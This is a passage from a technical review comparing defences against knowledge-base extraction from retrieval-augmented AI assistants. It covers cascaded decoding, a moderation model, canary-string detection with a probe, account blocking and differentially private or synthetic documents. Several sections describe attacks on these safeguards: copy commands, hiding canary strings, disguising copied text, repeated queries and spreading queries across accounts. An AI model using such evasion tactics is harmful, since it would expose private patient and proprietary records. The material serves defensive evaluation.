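Against RAG-Thief, the cascade alone surprisingly worked best on every collection when DeepSeek was used for both roles, reducing recovery by 18% to 42%. The reductions were 7% to 30% with Qwen and Gemma, which had a separate draft model. DeepSeek's two roles differed only in temperature, so some of the benefit may come from more random word choice, which makes exact copying harder. Li and colleagues didn't test one model at a higher temperature, which would be much simpler to run than the cascade.

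### Accuracy

GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the answers to ordinary questions were correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the operator adds RAGFort.

| Collection | Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | 68.16 → 66.57 | 61.36 → 61.12 | 69.64 → 68.88 |
| Enron emails | 99.10 → 98.85 | 97.50 → 97.60 | 99.25 → 99.15 |
| MathQA | 85.31 → 82.81 | 78.44 → 77.19 | 87.50 → 85.94 |

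Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points in eight of the nine results. The exception was Qwen-14B, which lost 2.50 points on MathQA, although Li and colleagues write that the drop is below two points for all models and datasets. The percentages fit a test of 320 questions, which would make the loss eight questions. The margins of error are about 1.5 points on each side, so chance could explain part of the loss.

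The RAGFort paper attributes the small losses mainly to the weaker draft models, not to the defence itself, and recommends a stronger draft model where accuracy matters. But the draft model is part of the defence, so an operator who installs RAGFort gets the draft model's mistakes as well. DeepSeek also lost 1.25 points on MathQA with no weaker model involved.

### Training, reindexing and a second model

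To use RAGFort, an operator has to cluster each knowledge base, train an embedding model for it and build a complete new index. Xie and colleagues note that the computation needed to redo the embeddings grows in proportion to the size of the collection. If the clinic began treating a new group of diseases, it would probably have to repeat the clustering and training.

The operator also has to run two models and read their probabilities for every possible next token, which rules out a commercial model that returns only text. The models must share a vocabulary so that their probabilities can be compared token by token. In the tests, both models in each pair came from the same model family.

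The two groups disagree about how much computing RAGFort needs to answer a question, measured in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations a model performs. Li and colleagues report that for Qwen-14B on the medical data, the count fell from 38.03 trillion to 19.40 trillion because the small model did much of the large model's work. Xie and colleagues, who compared RAGFort with their own defence, report that it used an average of 3.25 times as many FLOPs as no defence. They also write that the cascade can nearly double the time a user waits.

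Part of the gap may come from the choice of models. Li and colleagues added a smaller model to a large generator, whereas Xie and colleagues assume a reference model at least about as large as the generator. But a reduction is hard to reconcile with RAGFort's published algorithm, in which the reference model computes probabilities for every drafted token. This method, speculative decoding, saves time because the large model can check several tokens at once. It doesn't save arithmetic. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) contains a formula for the total. If the draft model proposes $\gamma$ tokens at a time, needs a fraction $\hat c$ of the reference model's operations per token, and has a share $a$ of its tokens accepted, the number of operations is multiplied by

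$$\frac{(1-a)(\gamma\hat c+\gamma+1)}{1-a^{\gamma+1}}$$

If the draft model is half the size of the reference model and proposes five tokens at a time, the system needs about 2.3 times as much computation as the reference model alone when it accepts 80% of the tokens, and about 1.4 times as much when it accepts nearly all of them. The DeepSeek results are the oddest, because the operation count barely changed (from 20.37 to 20.83 trillion) although the same model was both drafting and checking. The count may have left out some of the checking. An operator should therefore plan for more computation.

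### Attackers who know about RAGFort

Li and colleagues didn't test RAGFort against an attacker who had adapted to it. RAG-Thief and DGEA are both older than RAGFort, and neither accounts for separated topics or a second model. The same is true of Pirates of the RAG, which Xie and colleagues ran against RAGFort.

The code for RAGFort is public, and several adapted attacks would be easy to try. An attacker could list the likely topics in advance and attack each cluster separately, instead of relying on extracted text to lead from one cluster to the next. Asking for the chunks in French might weaken the copying term, because the rule depends on the probability of the stored English text, which would be low under both models.

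Repeating a query might also work, since the system picks tokens partly at random. If the cascade lowered the chance of copying a chunk from 80% to 40% per attempt, and the attempts were independent, three attempts would give a 78% chance of copying it at least once. Li and colleagues don't plot recovery against the number of queries, so readers can't tell how much repetition would help.

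## Detecting extraction: moderation models and canary strings

RAGFort changes how the agent retrieves and writes for every user. A detector leaves the documents, index and generator unchanged, and intervenes only when a query or an answer looks like part of an extraction attack. Ordinary users it doesn't flag get nearly the same answers as before, so detection can reduce answer quality very little overall. However, it blocks some ordinary users' answers by mistake, requires extra computation, and doesn't stop the attacker from keeping whatever it misses.

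### A general moderation model

An operator may already run a moderation model, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Coşğun and colleagues tested whether one would stop extraction. They added Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to the five agents they had attacked with SNAPRAG. Llama Guard first checked the full prompt, including the retrieved chunks and the attacker's copying command. If it labelled the prompt unsafe, the agent returned a fixed refusal. Otherwise the generator wrote an answer, and Llama Guard checked that too. Blocked queries still counted towards the attacker's budget, which was 2,000 queries for the first three agents in the table and 1,000 for the other two.

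| Knowledge base | Queries blocked | Chunks recovered: no defence | Chunks recovered: Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ | 16.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Mini-Wikipedia | 40.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Neural Bridge RAG | 10.8% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| TREC-COVID | 6.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SciDocs | 1.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Llama Guard had much the same effect as limiting the attacker to fewer queries. On Mini-Wikipedia, it let through 1,184 of the 2,000 queries, and SNAPRAG recovered 50.7% of the chunks. Without a defence, SNAPRAG had recovered 50.6% after 1,000 queries. An attacker could probably make up for most of the blocked queries by sending more. On the same agent, Llama Guard barely affected RAG-Thief, which recovered 55.9% of the chunks with the defence and 56.2% without it.

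Llama Guard is poorly suited to detecting extraction because its developers built it to recognise harmful content, not copying. According to its model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, they aligned it with a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group. Every SNAPRAG query ended with the same copying command, but the share of blocked queries ranged from 1.2% to 40.8%, so the command alone can't explain the blocks.

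The blocks mostly reflected the subject of the documents. "Specialized Advice" accounted for 80% of the unsafe labels on Mini-BioASQ and 91% on TREC-COVID. On Mini-Wikipedia, half the unsafe labels were for "Hate", perhaps because encyclopaedia articles cover wars and persecuted groups. "Intellectual Property", the hazard closest to copying, accounted for 142 of the 816 unsafe labels on Mini-Wikipedia but only one of the 67 on TREC-COVID.

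Llama Guard might also block ordinary users for the same reasons. When the clinic's patient asks about ibuprofen, the prompt also contains medical exchanges, which Llama Guard could label as specialised advice. Coşğun and colleagues sent no benign queries to the defended agents, so they didn't measure how often this would happen.

### How CanaryRAG detects copying

CanaryRAG, the defence by Xie and colleagues, looks for the copying itself. It is named after stack canaries, which protect programs by placing a known value in memory next to data that an attacker may want to overwrite. An attack that overflows the memory also changes this value, and the program stops when it detects the change.

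CanaryRAG inserts random strings such as "QX7FJ29ZK", called canary strings, into the retrieved chunks just before the generator receives them. The stored documents stay the same. The strings aren't words and are unrelated to any question, so they are unlikely to appear in an ordinary answer. If the generator copies a chunk, it will probably copy the strings too. Xie and colleagues found this by experiment, and it may not hold for every generator.

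An agent usually sends its answer to the user while the generator is still writing. CanaryRAG holds back the newest text in a buffer and checks it before release. If $B_{i-1}$ and $B_i$ are neighbouring pieces of the answer, each at most $L$ tokens long, the system joins them into a window:

$$W_i=B_{i-1}\,\Vert\,B_i$$

The system sends $B_{i-1}$ to the user only if $W_i$ contains no canary string. $L$ must be at least the length of the longest canary string. Suppose each piece has ten tokens, and an eight-token canary string starts in the last three tokens of one piece and continues into the next. Neither piece contains the whole string, but the window does, so the system stops the answer before the user sees either piece.

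The user may already have received earlier pieces, so Xie and colleagues put the strings at the beginning of sentences. A string at the end of a long sentence would reach the buffer only after the attacker had received most of the sentence.

An attacker who knows about the canary strings can try to keep them out of the answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second generation in parallel as a probe, which Xie and colleagues call the oracle path. The system adds an instruction to the user's query that should make a model reproduce a chunk, including its strings. It gives this modified query and one randomly chosen retrieved chunk to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The user never sees the output.

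In the probe, the strings are supposed to appear. Because the probe contains the user's own query, any instruction there to remove or disguise the strings should affect the probe as well. If the system inserts $m$ different strings and finds $a$ of them in the answer and $b$ in the probe's output, it usually raises an alarm when

$$a\ge 1\quad\text{or}\quad b<m-1$$

The second condition allows for one missing string, since a model sometimes makes a copying mistake. It also means the system needs at least two strings, because $b$ can't be negative.

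Consider the patient's question about ibuprofen and an attacker's request to copy the retrieved text, with and without an attempt to hide the strings:

| Query | Strings in the answer | Strings in the probe's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" | None | All | No alarm |
| Request to copy the text | Some or all | All | Alarm from the answer |
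| Request to copy the text but hide the strings | None | Several missing | Alarm from the probe |

To escape both checks, an attacker needs a query that keeps the strings out of the answer but leaves them in the probe's output. This is difficult because the same query goes into both generations. However, the probe has an extra instruction, only one chunk and sometimes a different model, so the query could affect the two generations differently.

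The probe can also detect extraction late. The system can detect a string in the answer as soon as it appears, but it can detect that a string is missing from the probe's output only after the probe has passed the point where the string should be. By then, the agent may have sent part of a disguised copy to the attacker. Xie and colleagues don't say whether the answer waits for the probe, but they report almost no added delay, which suggests that it doesn't wait long.

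### False alarms and computation

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.13% of benign queries to agent A, 0.08% to agent B and 0.15% to agent C. It barely changed BERTScore. If the clinic's patients asked 2,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.13% would interrupt two or three answers daily.

Xie and colleagues don't give the number of benign queries, so these rates could rest on very few false alarms. For example, a rate of 0.08% could mean one false alarm in 1,250 queries, in which case the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.45%.

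The rate also depends on what ordinary users ask for. For example, a patient who says "Answer only yes or no" might stop the probe from reproducing its strings, and a nurse who asks for the exact wording of a protocol might trigger the check on the answer.

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones if attacks are rare. Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 100,000 queries, of which 100 belong to an attack. With a detection rate of 99.2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.13%, about 99 of the attack queries and about 130 of the 99,900 ordinary queries would raise an alarm. More than half of the alarms would be false, so the operator shouldn't treat a single alarm as proof of an attack.

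Xie and colleagues report that CanaryRAG used 1.90 times as much computation as no defence, compared with 4.80 times for summarisation. The summariser processes every retrieved chunk, whereas the probe runs once per query. The amount of computation the probe needs doesn't depend on the size of the main generator. The generators tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter probe was a large addition. With a generator ten times the size, the extra computation might be closer to 9% than 90%. But Xie and colleagues didn't test whether a probe responds to an attacker's instructions in the same way as a much larger generator. The operator also needs spare hardware to run both models at once.

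### Detection rates against adapted attacks

Xie and colleagues designed attacks to evade CanaryRAG on agent A. Some told the generator to leave out the canary strings, and others disguised the copied text. Both kinds also postponed the copying until after a harmless task, in the hope that the probe would behave normally first.

| Attack | Detected without the probe | Detected with the probe |
|---|---|---|
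| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Leaves out the strings and postpones copying | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Disguises the text and postpones copying | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The probe makes little difference against ordinary extraction, but without it CanaryRAG would miss about half of the first kind of adapted attack and three-quarters of the second. Xie and colleagues give one rate for all disguises, including encodings and paraphrases, so readers can't tell whether CanaryRAG detected paraphrases as reliably as encoded copies.

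The position of the strings also affected the result, especially for adapted attacks:

| Position of the strings | Ordinary attacks detected | Adapted attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Between chunks | 97.4% | 88.4% |
| At the end of sentences | 98.1% | 93.0% |
| At the beginning of sentences | 98.2% | 94.1% |

Strings between chunks are the least likely to disturb the text, but an attacker who copies only part of a chunk may not copy one. The difference between the two positions within chunks is small, and Xie and colleagues don't consider it significant. The two columns may also describe different set-ups, since the 98.2% matches the earlier result without the probe and the 94.1% matches a result with it.

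*RAGLeak*, by a separate research group, tests CanaryRAG by the amount of text an attacker obtains. Without a defence, a plain request to repeat the retrieved text succeeded in 3% to 67% of attempts, depending on the generator and collection. With CanaryRAG, it succeeded in at most 9%. CanaryRAG did little against *RAGLeak*'s own attack, in which the attacker tampers with the generator before the operator installs it. However, Xie and colleagues designed CanaryRAG only for attackers who send queries.

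Xie and colleagues do not report chunk recovery for adapted attacks, so we can only roughly estimate what an attacker might recover if nobody blocked the account. At a detection rate of 94.1%, the system misses about 88 of 1,500 attack queries. If each missed query copied five chunks at random from agent A's 500, the attacker would obtain about 59% of the collection.

The real figure could be much lower, because some missed queries may copy nothing and real retrieval repeats chunks more often than random retrieval. It could also be higher if detected queries leak text before the system stops them. Still, the estimate is far above the 2.4% that CanaryRAG allowed on agent A in the ordinary recovery test.

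### Blocking a user after several alarms

CanaryRAG is much more effective if the operator blocks users who set off repeated alarms. Xie and colleagues propose blocking a user who sets off at least $k$ alarms within $W$ queries. If the system detects each attack query with probability $d$, and the attacker sends nothing else, the expected number of missed queries before the block is

$$\frac{k(1-d)}{d}$$

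With $d=0.941$ and $k=3$, blocking at the third alarm would reduce the expected number of missed queries from 88 to 3 × 0.059 / 0.941, or about 0.2.

The rule must also avoid blocking ordinary users. If each benign query sets off a false alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of false alarms $X$ in $W$ queries follows a binomial distribution. The probability of wrongly blocking the user is

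$$\Pr[X\ge k]=\sum_{i=k}^{W}\binom{W}{i}p^i(1-p)^{W-i}$$

At the highest measured false-alarm rate, 0.15%, a user who sends 100 queries has about a 5 in 10,000 chance of setting off three or more false alarms, and about a 5 in 10 million chance of setting off five or more. The next table also includes a false-alarm rate of 1%, in case real users set off more alarms than the test queries did. The last column uses the 23.4% detection rate for disguised text without the probe, to show how much the result depends on the probe.

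| Alarms before a block | Wrongly blocked in 100 queries, 0.15% rate | Wrongly blocked in 100 queries, 1% rate | Expected misses, 94.1% detection | Expected misses, 23.4% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 in 10,000 | 8 in 100 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 5 in 10 million | 3 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 16.4 |
| 10 | Less than 1 in a trillion | Less than 1 in 10 million | 0.6 | 32.7 |

A threshold of three alarms would be a poor choice at a 1% false-alarm rate, since it would block about one ordinary user in 12. But as long as detection stays reliable, raising the threshold from three to ten adds less than half a missed query on average.

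These probabilities apply to one run of 100 queries. A nurse who sends 100 queries a week for 50 weeks has about a 2.4% chance of being wrongly blocked at some point under the three-alarm rule, even if the count resets each week.

The binomial formula also assumes that false alarms are independent, and they probably aren't, because people tend to ask for similar things repeatedly. Suppose 1% of the clinic's users are nurses who often ask for exact wording, 15% of their queries set off an alarm, and nobody else sets off any. The overall false-alarm rate is still 0.15%, but in 100 queries each nurse would set off 15 alarms on average and would almost certainly reach the limit, whether it was three or five. The rule would block about 1% of all users, which for a limit of five is about 20,000 times the share the formula predicts.

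The 5.9% of attacks that go undetected may also be related, coming from a few kinds of query that nearly always escape detection rather than from chance failures across all queries. An attacker who found such a query could keep using it and might never reach the third alarm. CanaryRAG visibly stops an answer when it detects copying, so the attacker can learn which queries get caught. A better test would let an attack program adjust its queries after each alarm and then measure how many chunks it recovers.

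Blocking also requires the operator to know which queries come from the same person. Under the three-alarm rule, an account would send about 3.2 attack queries on average before it was blocked, so an attacker would need about 470 accounts to send all 1,500 queries. Getting that many would be difficult if the clinic checks each patient's identity before opening an account, but it might be easy on a public website with no login.

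Several people may also share one account. If 20 nurses each send 100 queries a week through the same login, a 0.15% false-alarm rate will produce three false alarms a week on average. An operator who blocks accounts after three alarms in a week would have a 58% chance of blocking all 20 nurses that week, even if the false alarms were independent.

Other detectors that follow users over time depend on the same assumption. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, describe AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an agent's standing instructions rather than its documents. They assume that all queries in an attack belong to one session, and they exclude attackers who cooperate across accounts.

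### When the attacker never asks for a copy

In an implicit attack, every query resembles the patient's question about ibuprofen. The generator answers in its own words and leaves out the canary strings. The probe contains no instruction to hide anything, so it reproduces the canary strings as usual. Neither check raises an alarm, even though the answer may pass on a useful fact. CanaryRAG should therefore flag such queries about as rarely as ordinary ones. At agent A's false-alarm rate of 0.13%, 1,000 implicit queries would set off about one alarm.

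Canary strings could still help in two situations. The generator may occasionally quote a sentence along with its string without being asked to. An attacker may also use ordinary questions to learn what the collection contains and then ask for copies, which CanaryRAG can detect. But canary strings offer almost no protection if the attacker only wants the answers to ordinary questions.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues suggest detecting implicit attacks by tracing how a user's successive queries are related, but they haven't tested this against RAGCrawler.

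AdvGuard compares each query with the user's earlier queries and links it to the most similar one if the two are close enough. A neural network then examines the pattern of links for signs of an attack. Nayan and colleagues report that AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of attacks on standing instructions, with false-alarm rates of up to 3.4%.

AdvGuard may not work as well for documents. Someone trying to extract one set of instructions tends to ask for the same thing in different words, which creates many links between queries. RAGCrawler, by contrast, discards any new query too similar to an earlier one. The false-alarm rate is also too high for the three-alarm rule. If 3.4% of benign queries set off alarms independently, about two-thirds of ordinary users would reach three alarms within 100 queries.

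For documents, the number of different chunks a user's queries have retrieved may be a better sign of extraction. An attack like RAGCrawler has to reach much of the collection, while a patient who asks about one illness should need only a small part of it. The operator can count these chunks from the retrieval logs without reading the answers. A doctor who uses the assistant all day might also retrieve hundreds of different exchanges, so the clinic would need a higher limit for staff than for patients.

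## Differential privacy and synthetic replacement documents

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the agent's answers, even if attackers know the method or use an untested attack. It works without detecting the attack, so it also applies to attackers who could get past a detector by asking ordinary questions.

### The inequality

Suppose the clinic has two versions of its knowledge base, which are identical except that only one contains a conversation between a patient, Anna, and her doctor. Two collections that differ by one record are called neighbours. A differentially private agent chooses its words partly at random, so every possible answer has some probability under each version. If $M$ is the agent, the agent is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

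$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), and a smaller value means stronger protection. Suppose $\delta=0$ and the agent gives a certain answer once in 1,000 attempts when Anna's exchange is not in the collection. With $\varepsilon=1$, adding the exchange can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With $\varepsilon=10$, the rate can rise by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the agent could give the answer every time.

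The budget also limits how well an attacker can guess whether Anna's exchange is in the collection. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, an attacker is right at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the time. This is 73% for $\varepsilon=1$ and 99.995% for $\varepsilon=10$. Zhang (2026) compares five private RAG systems in *From One Query to Many* and notes that three use a budget near 10 as their main setting. Zhang found no justification for this value based on real deployments and concludes that it reflects where the methods become useful.

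The number $\delta$ (delta) allows for rare failures. An agent that published each exchange in full with probability $\delta$ would still satisfy the inequality. With 3,000 exchanges and $\delta=0.001$, it would expose three on average, so $\delta$ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of exchanges.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. All five systems protect single documents, but a patient may have several. If Anna has 20 exchanges, a budget of 10 per document guarantees her only a budget of 200. The failure term $\delta$ grows even faster. With $\varepsilon=10$ and $\delta=0.0001$ per document, the general bound on $\delta$ exceeds 1 for just two documents, and any system satisfies the inequality when $\delta$ is that large.

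### Voting on each token

In ordinary RAG, all the retrieved chunks go into one prompt, so a single chunk can determine the whole answer. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, prevent this by splitting the documents among several copies of the model:

1. The retriever selects, for example, 50 documents, and the system gives one to each of 50 copies of the model at random.
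2. Each copy reads the question, its own document and the answer so far, and votes for the next token.
3. The system adds random noise to the vote counts and writes the token with the highest noisy count. Only the most popular tokens take part, because noise spread over a vocabulary of 50,000 would often make a wrong token win.
4. The copies vote again on the token after that.

Anna's exchange can change at most one vote. If 40 copies choose "paracetamol" and six choose "codeine", neither that vote nor the noise is likely to change the result. If Anna's phone number appears only in her exchange, it gets one of the 50 votes and will almost certainly lose.

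Each noisy vote uses up part of the privacy budget. If each vote uses 2, a budget of 10 is enough for five tokens. Koga and colleagues give the example of a question about what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, where the answer stops one word too early, at "The Great Gatsby is a".

Their improved method, DPSparseVoteRAG, also asks the model for the next token without any documents. If roughly half the voters or more choose the same token, the system writes it without using privacy budget on a vote. It uses budget for a vote only when the documents would change the answer. In the example, "Gatsby" follows from the question and needs no vote, which leaves budget for "novel". The agreement check also reads private text, so it needs noise too, and half the budget used for each vote covers the checks before it.

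Koga and colleagues tested both methods on questions from two public datasets, with Wikipedia as the document collection. With a privacy budget of 10 per answer, a small model answered 57% of trivia questions correctly using DPSparseVoteRAG, compared with 49% using the method that used privacy budget on every token. DPSparseVoteRAG mostly needed a budget of at least 10 to beat the same model without documents. The researchers excluded questions with fewer than 20 relevant Wikipedia passages, because a fact found in only a few documents can't win the vote.

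*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) tests DPSparseVoteRAG against extraction by repeatedly querying a collection of company emails. The undefended system leaked 13 items. DPSparseVoteRAG leaked none with privacy budgets of 1, 5 and 10, and two with a budget of 20. The test measured text quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the correct text better. Perplexity was 2.87 with unprotected retrieval and 3.31 with no retrieval. DPSparseVoteRAG scored 2.96 with a budget of 10 but 42.17 with a budget of 1, the strictest setting, which is far worse than using no retrieval.

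Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reduce the loss in answer quality by releasing only keywords. The model drafts one answer from each of 80 documents, and the system counts how many drafts contain each word. If a noisy test finds a clear gap between the most common words and the rest, the model uses those common words to write the final answer. On one set of questions, the word-overlap score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 21.7 without documents to 22.6 with a privacy budget of 2 and 25.2 with a budget of 8. A budget of 1 gave little or no gain. Most correct answers in these tests are one to four tokens long, so the method may work less well for a patient who needs an explanation.

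### What a long attack does to the budget

The budgets in the last three tests apply to a single answer. Under basic composition, if each of $T$ answers is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private, together they are $(T\varepsilon,T\delta)$-differentially private. The table shows how quickly the total grows, and how well the best possible attacker could then guess whether Anna's exchange is in the collection.

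| Answers | Total at 0.1 per answer | Best possible guess | Total at 10 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 73.1% | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 150 | Practically 100% | 15,000 |

The last row matches the 1,500 attempts that Xie and colleagues allowed their attackers. After that many answers at 10 each, the guarantee is worthless. The attacker may still learn little in practice, but the operator's only evidence for this would be attack tests. To keep the total at 10, each answer would have to use less than 0.007, which is far too little for a useful vote.

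More exact composition formulas reduce the total privacy budget only slightly. Zhang reports that for 100 answers with a budget of 1 each, the best general formula gives a total of 83.5 instead of 100. With a budget of 2 each, it gives 199.6 instead of 200.

### Budgets for documents instead of answers

Most documents are irrelevant to most questions. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make the privacy budget last longer. Its method, MURAG, gives every document its own budget and draws on it only when the document's relevance to a query exceeds a threshold. Once a document's budget runs out, the system stops using that document. If each document can serve $M$ queries with a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ each, the total loss is at most $M\varepsilon$, however many queries the attacker sends.

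In the main tests, each document could be used for only one query. Over 100 unrelated questions with a total privacy budget of 10, MURAG usually beat the model without documents. Running DPSparseVoteRAG separately for each question needed a total budget of more than 1,000 to do as well.

The disadvantage is that the most useful documents disappear first. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to 1% of queries has an even chance of being gone after about 70 queries, and one relevant to a quarter of queries will probably be gone after three. An extraction attack would also use up documents, so even though the attacker would learn little about any one patient, the clinic's real patients would get answers based on fewer and fewer documents.

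*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SparsePay-RAG, which has the best published results at low total privacy budgets. It sorts the documents into topics that a language model wrote without seeing the documents, and uses each topic for at most five queries. It decides whether a token needs the documents based on how confident the model is without them. This step uses none of the privacy budget because it reads no private text. When SparsePay-RAG uses the documents, it limits and randomises only the difference they make to the model's predictions.

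The next table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The budgets cover all 100 queries in each test.

| Method | General questions correct: budget 1 | General questions correct: budget 10 | Medical BERTScore: budget 1 | Medical BERTScore: budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 79% | 79% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG | Failed | 12% | Failed | Failed |
| MURAG | 63% | 78% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
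| SparsePay-RAG | 83% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Unprotected documents | 85% | 85% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

DPSparseVoteRAG failed because it ran out of privacy budget partway through its answers. An operator could have the model answer without documents when the budget runs out, so the 12% overstates the harm. The medical scores are hard to interpret because even unprotected documents raised BERTScore by only 0.05.

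The limit of five uses per topic would matter much more in a real deployment than in a test with 100 queries. The medical collection had 1,000 topics, so at most 5,000 queries could draw on its documents. If the clinic's patients asked 2,000 questions a day, they would use up the 5,000 queries in less than three days.

Sun and colleagues also ran a membership attack, sending 30 questions about each target document. They measured its success by the probability that it scores a stored document above one that isn't stored, so guessing gives 0.5. This probability fell from 0.717 without protection to 0.503 with a total privacy budget of 1. In a similar test of MURAG with a budget of 10, it fell from about 0.6 to about 0.5. But the guarantee at a budget of 10 still allows a nearly perfect attack, so, as Zhang points out, the MURAG result is evidence only about one attack on one collection.

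### A private collection made once

An operator can create a private synthetic collection once and answer every query from it. Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the original data, uses no more of the privacy budget, a property called post-processing. The operator can therefore answer any number of queries from the synthetic collection without using more of the budget.

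*Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, DP-SynRAG. A language model picks keywords from each document, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts, then groups documents by the most common keywords. The model rephrases all the documents in a group at once. For each token, the system limits each document's influence on the prediction, adds up the predictions and samples the next token from the total. This produces one new text per group that reflects what its documents have in common.

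The table compares DP-SynRAG with DP-RAG, a method that uses privacy budget for every answer. It shows the share of correct answers or successful recommendations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DP-SynRAG had a total privacy budget of 10 in every test.

| Test | No documents | DP-SynRAG | DP-RAG (total budget) | Unprotected documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented diseases, 1,000 queries | 0% | 61.3% | 48.9% (about 10,000) | 86.2% |
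| Film recommendations, 500 queries | 43.6% | 54.1% | 56.8% (about 5,000) | 70.8% |
| Quiz questions, 102 queries | 88.2% | 91.2% | 84.9% (about 1,000) | 95.1% |

The disease test is the most informative because the model can't know the answers from its training. On that test, DP-SynRAG kept about 70% of the benefit of the documents, with a privacy budget roughly a thousand times smaller than DP-RAG's.

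Mori and colleagues then tried to extract patients' names with 100 questions of the form "Who is the patient diagnosed with [disease]?" The Llama model revealed 81 full names from the original documents and an average of one from the synthetic collection. Across 1,000 ordinary queries, using the synthetic collection reduced the number of names from 22 to 2.4.

The tests used $\delta=0.001$, which is a weak guarantee for a collection of thousands of records. The agent can't show patients the original exchanges as sources, because that would reveal them directly. New documents also use more of the privacy budget. If the clinic rebuilt the whole collection every week with a budget of 10, the total for an exchange that stayed in it for a year would reach 520. Mori and colleagues suggest refreshing only the affected parts.

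### SAGE: synthetic documents without a guarantee

SAGE, described in *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also replaces documents with synthetic ones, but without differential privacy. In the first stage, a language model extracts the important points from each document, such as symptoms, medical history and treatment, and a model writes a new document from them. In the second stage, one model compares the new document with the original and lists privacy problems, and another rewrites the new document until the first model accepts it. The system still searches the original documents but gives the generator the synthetic versions.

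In one example, the original describes a 25-year-old woman who has been married for five years and lost a fallopian tube after an ectopic pregnancy. Stage 1 removes the length of the marriage but keeps the age. Stage 2 makes the remaining personal details vaguer and keeps what a doctor would need.

The researchers used 250 prompts that asked about named diseases and 250 that contained random web text to attack a collection of medical dialogues. GPT-3.5 generated the responses to these prompts, and a Llama model wrote the ordinary answers.

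| Documents | Named diseases: cases extracted | Random text: outputs close to the originals | ROUGE-L of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 75 | 67 | 0.079 |
| Simple paraphrases | 42 | 50 | 0.095 |
| SAGE, stage 1 only | 12 | 0 | 0.096 |
| SAGE, both stages | 0 | 0 | 0.094 |

SAGE stopped both attacks without lowering the quality score. However, the model scored 0.077 without any documents, so the originals barely helped, and the test can't measure how much useful information SAGE kept. Tests on general questions are more informative. Without documents, the model scored 0.014 on one set and 0.015 on another. The originals raised both scores to 0.032, while SAGE's versions raised them to 0.032 and 0.027, respectively. Creating the synthetic versions cost about $0.003 per document, or about $630 for 200,000 dialogues.

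SAGE and DP-SynRAG can produce similar-looking text, but they protect Anna very differently. DP-SynRAG blends many documents and mathematically limits the influence of each. SAGE rewrites Anna's exchange alone and relies on a language model to detect every clue to her identity. If she has a rare disease, the rewrite may well keep that detail because it is medically useful. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE has no differential privacy guarantee, so the evidence for its privacy comes from the attacks they tried and from direct comparisons of the original and rewritten texts.

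In one such comparison, only one of 100 synthetic dialogues had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against its original. An attacker who copied the entire synthetic collection would therefore have a chunk recovery rate of about 1%, but would still have symptoms, diagnoses and advice from nearly every case.

### Why a manual is harder to protect than a patient

Differential privacy hides details specific to one record and preserves what many records share. In the disease test with another model, DP-SynRAG answered 79% of questions correctly when more than 150 documents named the disease, but under 1% when at most 30 did. This behaviour is mostly desirable for the clinic, because hundreds of exchanges may mention that ibuprofen can weaken blood pressure tablets, while only one contains Anna's diagnosis. But patients with rare diseases get little help from the documents.

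Differential privacy limits what answers reveal about any single chunk, which makes it a poor way to protect a proprietary repair manual. The agent may reveal a procedure in full if many chunks repeat it, but has to hide a procedure found in only one chunk, even from the company's own engineers. Treating the whole manual as one record doesn't help, because the agent's answers would then have to be almost the same as if the manual didn't exist. The company needs a defence that limits copying or the amount of material each user can collect.

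A low chunk recovery rate does not imply differential privacy. Suppose a defence protects 499 of 500 chunks, but the agent recites the remaining one, Anna's exchange, whenever someone asks. The recovery rate is 0.2%, as low as the best result that Xie and colleagues report for CanaryRAG in their main test. Yet adding Anna's exchange raises the probability of that answer from 0 to 1, which no value of $\varepsilon$ permits unless $\delta$ is 1. Even a rate of zero would not establish differential privacy, since an agent could confirm that Anna is a patient without copying any text from her exchange.

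## Comparing the defences on privacy and answer quality

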